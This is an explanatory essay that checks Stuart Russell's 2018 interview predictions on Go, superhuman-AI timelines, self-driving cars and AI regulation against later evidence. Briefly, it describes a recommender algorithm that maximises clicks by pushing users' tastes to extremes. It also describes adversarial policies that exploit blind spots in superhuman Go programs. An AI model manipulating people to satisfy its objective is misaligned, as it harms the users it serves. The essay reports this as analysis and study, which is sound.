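# Stuart Russell's 2018 interview with Lex Fridman: what he predicted and what happened

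## The interview and the claims that can be checked

Stuart Russell is a British computer scientist and a professor at the University of California, Berkeley. With Peter Norvig he wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which had become the standard textbook for AI students, as Conn noted in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016). On 9 December 2018 Lex Fridman, then a research scientist at MIT, published an interview with him about where AI was heading. The Lex Fridman Podcast's *Stuart Russell* (2018) lasts an hour and 26 minutes and covers topics from chess programs of the 1970s to the possible loss of human control over machines. Russell takes definite positions on Go, driving, the arrival of superhuman AI (AI that exceeds human ability in general, not in one game or task) and how to build machines that stay safe. Eight years later, there is much evidence to compare with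 those claims.

By 2018 Russell was also running a research centre on AI safety. In August 2016 the Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016) announced that he would lead it, with a founding grant of $5,555,550 over five years from Open Philanthropy, which hoped an academic centre would help establish AI safety as a research field. The centre studied value alignment, meaning methods for machines to learn what people want instead of relying on what their programmers wrote down. When Russell defends that approach in the interview, he is therefore defending his own research programme, which he set out for general readers ten months later in the book *Human Compatible*.

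Fridman introduced the conversation as part of an MIT course on artificial general intelligence and of his podcast, where it was episode nine. The course ran in January 2018 and took an engineering approach to possible routes towards human-level intelligence, according to Tenenbaum's *MIT AGI* (2018), the page for one of its guest talks. The interview came out almost a year after the lectures. It was probably recorded in autumn 2018, because Russell mentions a Californian law on bots that the governor signed on 28 September that year.

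### AI in December 2018

AI's most famous success at that point was in the board game Go. AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of his generation, four games to one in March 2016, and the top-ranked Ke Jie three to nothing in May 2017. Self-driving cars were AI's biggest commercial hope. Waymo, which grew out of Google, opened a paid taxi service to a few hundred people in the suburbs of Phoenix on 5 December 2018, four days before the interview appeared. The cars had a human driver behind the wheel.

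Language models drew far less notice. A large language model is a neural network that developers first train to predict text, and then to answer questions and carry out tasks. OpenAI had published its first GPT model in June 2018 and Google its BERT model in October, but these were research tools that specialists adapted to one narrow test at a time. ChatGPT came out four years later. Of the 17 talks for 2018 in MIT's *Lectures on Deep Learning, Robotics, and AI*, four concern self-driving cars or come from companies that build them, and none has language in its title. Neither Russell nor Fridman uses the phrase "language model" in the interview.

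Russell repeatedly talks about look-ahead, or search, which means working out the consequences of possible actions several steps ahead before choosing one. His early chess program did this. He wrote it at Imperial College in London while still at school. Every Wednesday he took a box of punched cards there and got eight seconds of computer time, five of which went on reading the cards and compiling the code (1:06). In the remaining three seconds, the program produced one move. He recalls that it searched eight moves deep.

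The number of possible sequences grows quickly as a program looks further ahead. If each side in chess has about 30 legal moves, there are 30⁸ sequences of eight moves, or about 650 billion. Russell's program used the standard remedy, alpha-beta search, which stops examining a move once one strong reply shows that it is worse than a move already examined. With the best possible ordering of moves, this cuts the count to about 2 × 30⁴, or 1.6 million. That is still a lot for three seconds on a 1970s machine, and Russell mentions extra tricks for ordering moves and pruning the tree. At Berkeley he went on to study how a program should decide which lines of play are worth examining (2:08), and the Othello and backgammon programs from that work did beat him. His views on Go and driving come out of this research.

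The other recurring term is the objective, or reward function, which is the quantity that people build or train a machine to maximize. In chess it might be the chance of winning, and in a social network's feed it might be clicks. Russell uses the feed to show how an objective that looks harmless can go wrong (54:03). An algorithm can get more clicks by learning what people like, but also by pushing their tastes to an extreme, which makes them easier to predict. The objective rewards clicks from both methods equally, although the people who chose it never asked for the second. Russell cites no study showing that this has happened, and calls it only a "reasonable argument" that such systems are helping to damage democracy (55:35).

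### What Russell claimed

The table follows the order of the conversation. Its times come from the complete transcript of the Lex Fridman Podcast episode.

| Time | Claim | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 4:19 | AlphaGo can play at a professional level even when it considers only the immediate result of each legal move | Technical statement |
| 14:47 | The real world differs from chess in ways that call for "qualitatively different algorithms" | Technical statement |
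| 22:30 | Heavy investment in AI could end in disappointment, as it did in the 1980s; a very visible failure is possible, with self-driving cars as the flagship | Conditional warning |
| 25:15 | Safe driving takes about eight nines of reliability, meaning one failure in 100 million | Technical statement |
| 29:29 | Driving needs a design very different from a rule-based system or an end-to-end system (a single trained network that turns sensor input directly into driving actions) | Technical statement |
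| 29:49 | A driving system without look-ahead can be pretty good, but not good enough | Technical statement |
| 43:07 | Machines must be uncertain about the objective they are meant to pursue | Safety thesis |
| 1:11 | Superhuman AI will probably take longer than 40 to 50 years | Dated forecast |
| 1:24 | That uncertainty is the core of "provably beneficial" machines, which provably serve the people they work for | Safety thesis |

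The forecast is the only claim here with a timeframe. Forty to fifty years from the interview is 2058 to 2068, and Russell's own expectation was later than that, so his forecast can't be confirmed for decades. Until then, the evidence is indirect and consists of newer surveys of researchers and machines' progress on work that people had thought far off. An early arrival would count heavily against his judgement but wouldn't strictly refute it, because he said "probably".

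Russell's technical claims can be tested without such a wait. Whether AlphaGo plays well without look-ahead can be tested by switching off its search and measuring how strongly it plays. For driving, the evidence is the cars' road record, together with knowledge of how the cars work. This evidence could refute Russell's claim more easily than confirm it. One fleet of end-to-end cars that drove safely without look-ahead would disprove it, but repeated failures would leave open the possibility that a larger network might succeed. His remark at 14:47 is the hardest to test because he never says how different an algorithm must be to count as qualitatively different. The two reasons he gives for it are that most of the world is hidden from any one observer and that people plan over billions or trillions of small steps.

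The safety thesis has to pass two tests. The first is whether a machine that is unsure of its objective really does defer to people, and under what assumptions. Mathematics can settle much of that. The second is whether developers have used the idea, since a correct theorem doesn't protect people if developers build their systems another way. Russell acknowledges the gap between theory and practice near the end of the interview, when he says that one can prove a theoretical machine beneficial to a theoretical person and still have a framework that fails to match the real world "in some crucial way" (1:25).

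Russell based his warning about disappointment on what happened to expert systems, programs that applied hand-written rules to problems of diagnosis and judgement. Companies rushed to adopt them in the mid-1980s. In Russell's account, many of them combined uncertain evidence by invalid methods, which people could fudge in small problems but not in large ones (21:09). The companies also paid $50,000 to $100,000 each for special workstations, and many saw no profit. Interest collapsed in what became known as an AI winter. In 2018 Russell thought the new technology was valid but limited in scope, and he saw companies setting up AI departments just as they had in the 1980s. A conspicuous failure would confirm only half of his warning unless it also caused a general loss of confidence that affected investment in the rest of AI.

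The table leaves out some of Russell's concerns that may prove important, because he gives no date or measure for checking them. For example, he fears that criminals will build unsafe systems even if safe ones exist (1:15), and that people will hand over so much of the running of civilisation that they forget how to do it themselves (1:16).

### Two proposals, and the law since

Russell also said what he thought governments should require. We can check what lawmakers have done about these proposals, but it would be unfair to count them as failed predictions if nobody acted on them.

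He wanted machines to identify themselves as machines (58:38). He did not object to a human-like voice, but said the system "should just say, I'm a machine in some form". He noted that California already had such a law, though a narrow one. It took effect in July 2019 and forbids using a bot to mislead people online about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote. Clearly disclosing the bot is enough to comply.

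The European Union has since gone much further. The European Commission's *Article 50*, the transparency article of the EU's AI Act, requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). It does not apply when it is already obvious that the system is an AI, and the Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act* limits it to systems built for a genuine two-way exchange. This is close to the general rule Russell asked for, with exceptions he did not mention.

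Russell's second proposal was to test algorithms in staged trials, as drugs are tested (53:45). His argument was about scale. A surgeon with a bad idea for an operation finds out after three or four patients, but a drug company sells billions of pills and may not learn that they cause heart attacks until six months or a year later, which is why the United States has a Food and Drug Administration. Russell argued that software is like the pills, because a programmer can type a loop that runs from one to five billion and affect the whole world with no regulator in between. Drug trials have set stages and criteria for passing each one, but Russell said "we haven't even thought about what those would be for algorithms" (57:51).

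Neither the EU nor California now requires anything so strict. The EU's AI Act comes closer, since it will require providers of "high-risk" systems to assess them against set requirements before sale. But legislators have postponed part of those rules, some until 2028, according to El Español's *El AI Act entra en una nueva fase* (2026). California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, but they can release a model without a state-run trial or a permit.

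Fridman asked whether regulation would have to wait for a disaster. Russell hoped not, but he said that by the time anyone might have overseen nuclear weapons, an arms race and a war had already begun (1:06).

### The transcripts

The words attributed to Russell come from machine-made transcripts. The complete one is from *Lexicap*, a collection that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy made by running the podcast's audio through Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition program. A second site also has a transcript of the episode, with timestamps that differ by some seconds. That site labels its transcript of the MIT course's opening lecture "Whisper Transcript". If it also used Whisper for the interview, agreement between the two transcripts on a phrase is weaker confirmation than it looks.

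Most of the errors are harmless. King Midas loses "his father, his drink" in one version and "his food and his drink" in the other. Russell's "gorilla problem", about a species outmatched by a cleverer one, becomes a "guerrilla problem". A few errors change the meaning. One version has Russell crediting "significant progress" in the perception systems of self-driving cars, while the other has a garbled clause that omits the progress (24:00). The versions also disagree on whether Fridman says pedestrians take advantage of a timid car (31:10). Speaker labels are mostly missing or unreliable, so anyone quoting the interview should check both the words and the speaker against the audio.

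Searching the text for Russell's technical terms can also mislead. The phrase "inverse reinforcement learning", the usual name for inferring a person's objective from their behaviour, never occurs in the conversation, but Russell describes the idea at 45:11. He explains that a person's choices give the machine information about the true objective, which the machine can use to serve the person better.

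## Go programs, missing breakthroughs and the date of superhuman AI

In the interview, Russell says AlphaGo is strong because it can judge at a glance how promising a position is and can look 40 to 60 moves ahead along the few lines of play that seem worth exploring (5:31). It has to be selective because no computer could follow every line that far. Russell puts the number of possibilities at 10²⁰⁰, which is too high. Even if all 361 points of the board were open at every turn, 60 moves would give 361⁶⁰ sequences, or about 10¹⁵³, which is still far too many for a complete search.

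Russell decides which lines of play deserve attention by asking whether more thought could change the choice of move (6:28). Suppose one move leads to a certain draw, while another looks slightly worse but might win. More thought about the draw is a waste of time because the player already knows its value, but thinking about the other move could reveal a win.

### AlphaGo without look-ahead

Google DeepMind (2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero as a version that learned Go without studying any human games. It began with random moves, played against itself, and went on to beat the program that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, give the rule by which it directs its search. At each position the program explores the move with the highest value of

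Q + c × P × √T / (1 + N)

Here Q is the average result of exploring the move so far, P is the probability the neural network gave the move before exploring it, N is the number of times the program has explored it, and T is the total number of explorations for all moves from that position. The constant c sets how strongly the search favors exploration. Suppose c = 1 and T = 100. A move with Q = 0.3, P = 0.5 and N = 91 scores about 0.35, while a move with Q = 0.2, P = 0.3 and N = 9 scores 0.50. The program therefore explores the second move next, even though its Q and P are lower, because it has explored that move far less.

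This is close to Russell's principle but cruder, because the formula counts visits without estimating whether further search could change the decision. The program can therefore keep exploring a move whose value is already certain.

Russell finds AlphaGo's instant judgement more remarkable than its search. He says the program still plays at a professional level when it looks only one move ahead. Silver and colleagues ran something close to a test of this claim when they entered AlphaGo Zero's neural network, without search, in a tournament against complete Go programs. The network received an Elo rating of 3,055, compared with 3,144 for AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015. By the usual Elo formula, the network would win about 37% of games against AlphaGo Fan. Since Fan Hui was a low-ranked professional, Russell's description is fair if "professional" doesn't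 mean a top player.

With search switched on, AlphaGo Zero scored 5,185, which is 2,130 points more than the bare network. That gap implies that the bare network would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. Nobody has played such a match, and the estimate is extrapolated from much closer contests, but search clearly makes the program far stronger.

The experiment does not exactly match his description. The bare network plays the move to which it assigns the highest probability, without trying each legal move and comparing the resulting positions. Silver and colleagues give no rating for a player that makes that comparison. Their figure also applies only to AlphaGo Zero, since the networks in the versions that beat Fan Hui and Lee Sedol were first trained on human games.

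In one sense, the bare network does also depend on look-ahead. During training, AlphaGo Zero searched before every move, and DeepMind adjusted the network to predict what the search would choose. The training took 29 million games, while a professional who played ten games a day for 50 years would play fewer than 200,000. By the end, the network could often reproduce in one step what had once taken a long search.

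### Blind spots in a superhuman player

Russell also says that AlphaGo probably has a "superhuman ability to instantly tell" how promising a position is (4:11). Four years later he co-authored the best evidence against this, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022). He and his colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns in much the same way as AlphaGo Zero. They trained an adversary by having it play repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could use KataGo's network to predict its replies, but it had to follow the ordinary rules of Go.

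An early adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too soon, and a simple restriction on passing stopped it. The next adversary, which was harder to stop, got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture. This adversary lost to human amateurs. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and co-author, learned the method from its games and used it without computer help to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time.

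KataGo's developer then added ring positions to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested that defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). For the second, they put a copy of KataGo through nine rounds in which it learned to resist an adversary and the adversary learned to beat it again. For the third, they replaced KataGo's network with a vision transformer, a different design. Newly trained adversaries beat all three defences. The table shows how often adversaries won. "Visits" are roughly the number of positions KataGo examined before each move, and Tseng and colleagues consider KataGo superhuman from 64 visits.

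| Version of KataGo | Visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | 1 (no look-ahead) | 100% |
| 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% |
| December 2023, trained on ring positions | 512 | 91% |
| December 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024, with more such training | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
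| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |

The rows involve several adversaries. The 91% result came from a new trick that gets KataGo to give away two stones needlessly, and the other results came from variants of the ring. The result at 10 million visits is based on only 50 games.

Look-ahead reduced the losses but did not end them, probably because it relies on the same network to judge the positions it reaches. DeepMind never released AlphaGo, so outsiders could not attack it directly. Wang and colleagues cite the nearest test, in which an adversary built by Timbers and colleagues beat a replica of AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor, in 90% of games without search and 65% with 800 visits. Russell's "superhuman" therefore holds for the positions that arise in normal play, but in the ring positions the programs make errors that Tseng and colleagues say a novice can easily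 learn to avoid.

### Half a dozen breakthroughs

Russell recalls that researchers once expected Go to require a conceptual advance (17:46). People cope with the large board by dividing it into loosely connected regions. A program that could do the same might also handle ordinary life, where writing a paper and buying milk barely affect each other. AlphaGo did not need this method. Its design was not very different from that of the chess computer Deep Blue, or even Arthur Samuel's checkers program of the 1950s, and Russell calls this "a little bit disappointing" (19:26).

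The episode is a reason to be cautious about counting the breakthroughs AI still needs, because a well-trained network had made an expected one unnecessary. Russell nevertheless estimates that superhuman AI needs about half a dozen, on what he calls a very rough scale (1:11:34).

Russell doesn't list the missing breakthroughs for Fridman, but he did elsewhere. In getAbstract's *Access to Much Greater Intelligence Will Be a Step-Change in Our Civilization*, he names real understanding of language, control over one's own thinking, and cumulative learning, in which new concepts build on old ones. *Human Compatible* adds the discovery of high-level actions, which a machine needs to plan over long periods. In *Stuart J. Russell*, an interview with Ford published in 2018, he said that such breakthroughs "have nothing to do with bigger datasets or faster machines". Developers have since spent enormous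 sums on both, so there is now plenty of evidence against which to check that claim.

Machines have made the most progress in language. Russell's test for Ford was whether a machine could read a chemistry textbook and then solve real exam problems, showing its derivations. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored 4 out of 5 on Advanced Placement Chemistry, a US exam that includes written problems, although it had learned from a vast amount of text rather than one book. Research mathematics is now a much harder test. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 research problems, according to Retraction Watch. That was roughly 9% of the 4,000 or so problems the model had attempted, mostly from a single prompt, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). Russell had predicted some of this. In February 2020 he told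 the Carnegie Council (2020) that this would be "the decade where we figure out language", but added that the result would not be perfect.

Developers have also given machines some control over their own thinking. Since OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, they have trained language models to work through problems in writing, rewarding them for correct answers. Models trained this way tend to write more when a problem is harder. This resembles Russell's Othello research on choosing what to think about, except that the language models learn the behavior from rewards instead of being given a formula for the value of a thought.

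Long-term planning is harder to assess. Russell told Ford that AlphaZero's 20 or 30 steps of look-ahead would cover only a few milliseconds of a robot's movements. People manage by planning in large steps, such as "write another chapter", and filling in the details later, and he said nobody knew how a machine could invent such steps. Language models largely avoided the problem by learning the steps from what people had written. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues found that the best models in early 2025 could complete, with 50% reliability, tasks that take human experts about 50 minutes. That length had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. As of late 2026, leading models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

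AI models do less well when the goal is open-ended. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. Models are also still weak at cumulative learning. An agent can keep notes and reread them, but most deployed models do not change their networks as they work, so their discoveries do not become part of what they know unless someone trains them again.

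### Did scaling do it?

This record can be read as showing that Russell underestimated how much could be achieved by scaling up. Google researchers had published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017, more than a year before the interview. Much of the later progress in language came from giving similar networks far more data and computing power. Training on reasoning then partly closed another gap.

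Alternatively, one could count reasoning training, and perhaps training from human feedback, among the half-dozen breakthroughs. That would preserve Russell's premise, but it doesn't fit well with how he uses the word "breakthrough". He told Ford that Deep Blue's victory and then-recent successes in speech recognition demonstrated ideas that were decades old, and by that standard much of what language models have done also demonstrates older ideas.

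On either reading, fewer obstacles remain than in 2018. Six breakthroughs in more than 40 to 50 years would be at most about one every seven or eight years. Progress on language alone would match that pace, and partial progress on reasoning and planning puts the field ahead of it. This is only weak evidence about when superhuman AI will arrive, because the remaining problems may be the hardest, and Russell stresses that breakthroughs don't arrive on a schedule.

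In February 2026, Russell said, "I've never really bought into this scaling argument," and doubted that current technology could repay its investors, according to Infinity Compliance's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of $3 trillion AI bubble*. His technical reason, according to Stellar Moments' summary of a podcast from the same month, *We're Still Several Major Breakthroughs Away from AGI* (2026), is that developers train circuits, which are networks of fixed connections with adjustable strengths, while programs can express far more. He also complained that current systems may need billions of examples to learn what a person learns from four or five.

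Go illustrates the difference. A short program can define a connected group of stones of any size by starting with one stone and repeatedly adding every neighbour of the same colour until none are left. A network has to learn something equivalent from examples, so one would expect failures like KataGo's trouble with rings. But Tseng and colleagues suspect a different cause. They think a program that plays only against itself may never meet the positions that would expose its mistake.

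The argument is also weaker against language models than against KataGo's bare network. A language model that reasons in writing feeds each step back into itself, so it can repeat an operation many times. It can also write and run an ordinary program. Russell and the believers in scaling disagree mainly about whether this removes the limitation or only hides it. OpenAI's mathematics results, which came eight months after his February remarks, make it harder to argue that the approach has stalled.

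### The date

Russell says the median estimate among AI researchers for superhuman AI is 40 to 50 years, and that researchers in Asia expect it sooner (1:11:02). He doesn't name his source, but both details match a 2016 survey that Grace, Salvatier and colleagues published in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They asked researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In aggregate, the 352 who replied gave a 50% chance of this happening within 45 years, or by 2061. The figure was 30 years for respondents from Asia and 74 years for those from North America.

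The North American figure contradicts another of Russell's remarks, that very few people expect it to take more than 75 years (1:10:46). He also overstates the scepticism of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on AI, which he describes as calling superhuman AI "probably not even possible" (1:12:26). The study's 2016 report made that claim about a race of superhuman robots like those in films.

Later surveys have moved towards earlier dates:

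| Year | Question | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2061 |
| 2022 | The same | 2060 |
| 2023 | The same | 2047 |
| 2026 | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Grace, Stewart and colleagues, reports the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents. The 2026 figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Superforecasters are people with excellent records in forecasting contests.

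The last two rows don't establish a trend back towards later dates. The 2026 question leaves out physical work, which makes the milestone easier to reach, but it requires better performance than that of most professionals. Respondents also had to assume that the milestone would come this century, which removed the latest dates from their answers. The panel replied in April and May, before the mathematics results of the autumn.

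The wording of a question can affect forecasts more than the year it is asked. Respondents to the 2016 and 2023 surveys also estimated when machines would be able to take over every occupation completely, which sounds like nearly the same achievement. Their median answers were 2138 and 2116, about 70 years later than the medians for the main question, which changed by only 14 years between the surveys.

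The most useful comparison for Russell's forecast is one that keeps the question the same. In 2018 he expected a later date than the typical researcher did. By 2023 the typical researcher's estimate had moved to 2047, well before the 2058 to 2068 range that his remark implies. This puts him further from the consensus than in 2018, though the consensus may be wrong.

His forecast was also less precise than it sounds. He told Ford that it felt "quite futile" to put a number on it, because on 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms, and Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next morning. When pressed, he said he expected human-level AI in his children's lifetime. He mentioned a five-year-old in the Fridman interview (1:08:22), so this could mean any time up to the 2090s.

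In 2026 Russell doubted the present method but was also alarmed about where the industry was heading. In February he said that several major breakthroughs were still missing. That same month he compared the race between AI companies to Russian roulette, as Bove (2026) reported in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*. A few weeks earlier, in Handelsblatt's *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026), he had explained why AI might soon replace even top managers. In 2018 he had used Ford's corporate strategy as an example of what a machine might work on once it could understand language and act on what it understood.

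## Self-driving cars on the road since 2018

In the interview, Russell dates the first freeway drive by a self-driving car to 1987 and says the prototypes of 2018 were still doing much the same thing (23:40). The 1987 vehicle, a van built by the Munich engineer Ernst Dickmanns, steered itself along an empty stretch of autobahn at up to 96 km/h. Russell remembers it changing lanes and overtaking too, but Dickmanns's team didn't demonstrate that until the mid-1990s. There was still no finished product in 2018, more than 20 years after both demonstrations.

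Russell's group at Berkeley worked on self-driving cars in the 1990s and took members of Congress for rides on the freeway (24:12). The software could drive safely for a long time in simulation, where it had the position of every vehicle, even among badly behaved drivers. On real roads it couldn't detect cars and track pedestrians reliably enough, especially at night and in rain.

By 2018 Russell thought the hard part was "the weird stuff that happens" (26:16). He described a Google design in which vision software recorded cars, pedestrians and road signs in a database, and a 1970s-style set of rules then determined what the car did. Every day the engineers found something the rules didn't cover, such as a girl cycling the wrong way around a traffic circle. They kept adding rules, but the set was never close to complete.

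Chess programs handle new positions by looking ahead, and Russell wanted cars to do the same. He acknowledged that this is harder on the road. A chess opponent is always trying to win, but a driver with a turn signal on may be about to turn, may have forgotten the signal or may be drunk (28:29). The car has to estimate what other drivers intend, predict their paths and choose the safest path for itself, while allowing for how they will react. Russell thought an end-to-end network that couldn't look ahead would not drive safely enough, much as AlphaGo is far weaker without search.

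His Berkeley colleague Anca Dragan had been treating such encounters as a game between drivers. In one result, when nobody at a stop sign would go first, a car backed up a little to invite the others to go (32:10), a signal it had not been programmed to give.

### The reliability sum

Russell imagines a taxi driver who works eight hours a day for ten years (25:15). That is 8 × 3,600 × 365 × 10, or about 105 million seconds, and the driver could make a fatal mistake in any of them. Russell gets his eight nines from this figure. He says a vision system that detects 98.3% of vehicles has another seven orders of magnitude to go. The gap is closer to six, because missing 1.7% of vehicles is about 1.8 nines (−log₁₀(0.017) = 1.77), which leaves 6.2.

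A bigger problem is that eight nines is too low a standard. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car-safety regulator, estimated about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles for 2024, or one per 83 million miles. Driving that distance at 30 miles an hour takes about 10 billion seconds, so human drivers, including drunk and tired ones, achieve about ten nines. A fleet that barely met Russell's standard would kill someone about every 830,000 miles, roughly a hundred times as often as human drivers do.

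His comparison with the vision system errs in the other direction, because a missed detection is rarely fatal. A car scans the same object many times a second, often with several kinds of sensor. If each scan independently had a 1.7% chance of missing a vehicle, five scans in a row would all miss it about 1.4 times in a billion. Real errors are not independent, though, because whatever hides a pedestrian from a camera at one moment will probably still hide them a tenth of a second later.

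A self-driving car must also predict how the objects it detects will move. In March 2018, nine months before the interview, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each time it discarded its record of her earlier movements, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. The crash is better evidence for Russell's emphasis on prediction than his detection figure is.

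### Waymo's record

The best evidence on driverless cars comes from Waymo. The company reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, mostly in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. The service now covers 15 US cities and was giving more than 400,000 rides a week in February, according to Hong (2026) in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*. In *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Hubbard (2026) calculated from state data that Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in California alone in September. The company had about 4,000 vehicles in October and wants 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to Dimauro (2026) in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*.

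The table gives crashes per million miles, whoever was at fault.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

These are Waymo's own figures. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, most of them Waymo employees, published the method in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. They take Waymo's crashes from reports that every US operator must file with NHTSA, so outsiders can repeat the analysis. The human benchmark is the rate of police-reported passenger-vehicle crashes in the same counties, excluding freeways and weighted toward the areas where Waymo drives most. They raise the human rate for crashes with any injury, because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. They don't adjust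 the rates for crashes with serious injuries or crashes where an airbag deployed, which if anything favours the human drivers.

The benchmark is still fairly easy to beat because it includes drunk drivers and old cars. A sober driver in a new car would do better. Swiss Re, an insurer working with Waymo, partly addressed this by comparing insurance claims over 25 million miles. Even against recent car models, Waymo had 90% fewer bodily injury claims. Waymo's cars also had fewer people in them to hurt, since 47.9% of their Californian miles in the third quarter of 2026 carried no rider. But airbags deploy in empty cars too, and crashes that set off airbags were down 82%, the same drop as for injuries.

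The results by crash type are relevant to Russell's argument about other drivers. At intersections, where a car most needs to anticipate what others will do, Waymo had 15 injury crashes between vehicles, compared with 404 for the benchmark. The improvement was much smaller for front-to-rear crashes, with 88 compared with 169. These include crashes in which another driver hits a Waymo from behind, which the Waymo can do less to prevent.

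Deaths are too rare for a firm comparison, so Waymo doesn't report them separately yet. At the national rate, human drivers would have about three deaths in 271 million miles, and a fleet only as safe as they are would have a 4% chance of having none. Waymo's cars have been involved in fatal crashes, including one in San Francisco in January 2025 in which a speeding car ran into a line of stopped vehicles.

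The rate of crashes causing serious injury or death can be roughly compared with Russell's calculation. The percentages imply about three such crashes, compared with 58 expected from the benchmark. At 30 miles an hour, three crashes in 271.3 million miles is one in about 11 billion seconds, or ten nines of reliability. Human drivers reach just under nine. The Waymo figure is imprecise because it is based on so few crashes, but it has been fairly stable, with Waymo reporting a 92% reduction earlier, at about 170 million miles.

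### School buses, closed lanes and police signals

Waymo's cars still make mistakes in unusual situations. The Austin school district documented 19 cases of them breaking the law near school buses. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo updated its software and issued a recall in December 2025. In November 2026 NHTSA began investigating whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents under review had happened after Waymo finished installing it, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA has also been investigating a January crash in which a Waymo struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica.

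Waymo has had more trouble on freeways. It stopped using them for over two months in 2026 and returned at the end of July. In November California's Department of Motor Vehicles called its cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them from the state's freeways. Three had driven into closed construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions, and another had tried to get past a police car holding back traffic, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

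Days later, Waymo issued two recalls, as Sinkewicz (2026) reported in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other concerned places where police direct traffic by hand. Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the recalls covered all 4,488 of Waymo's vehicles, though The Machine Record cites a report of 3,871. Waymo said the closed-lane problem had caused no collisions or injuries and that the company was still working on a remedy.

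Russell was right that rare situations would be the hard part. If NHTSA finds that the school-bus update failed, that will also closely resemble his story of engineers endlessly adding rules. But Waymo didn't need to solve every rare situation for its cars to have fewer crashes than human drivers on city streets. Its crash comparison leaves out freeways, so it doesn't show whether the cars are safe there.

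### Look-ahead or a single network

Waymo's present software differs from both designs Russell rejected. In December 2025, the company described it as a large model whose parts can be trained together. It combines data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and uses a version of Google's Gemini model to interpret unusual scenes. It then predicts what other road users will do and generates possible paths for the car, and a separate onboard system checks the chosen path. An earlier Waymo model, MotionLM, forecasts the paths of several road users together, so each prediction takes the others into account.

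This is close to what Russell asked for. The car forecasts other people's behaviour before it chooses a path, although it plans only seconds ahead and searches far less deeply than a Go program. Training now handles much of what he expected engineers to do with explicit reasoning.

Tesla has moved the other way, toward end-to-end learning. In 2021 it presented an experimental parking planner that used an AlphaGo-style search guided by a neural network. The network cut the number of steps the search had to examine from nearly 400,000 to fewer than 300. But in 2024 Tesla released a version of its driving software in which a single network, trained on millions of video clips, replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city streets.

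That makes Tesla the best test of Russell's doubt about end-to-end systems, but its record is not yet conclusive. Its robotaxi service opened in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in each car, and Tesla began removing employees from some cars in January 2026. In October 2025 NHTSA began investigating about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that the software had run red lights and driven into the wrong lanes. Most of Tesla's mileage comes from private cars whose owners must supervise the software and take over when necessary, so its crash figures can't show how the software would perform unsupervised.

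Russell's claim would remain debatable even if Tesla clearly succeeded. "End-to-end" describes how a company builds and trains a system, and a network trained that way might learn internally to predict what other drivers will do. Russell would then be wrong about the design but right that driving requires some form of look-ahead.

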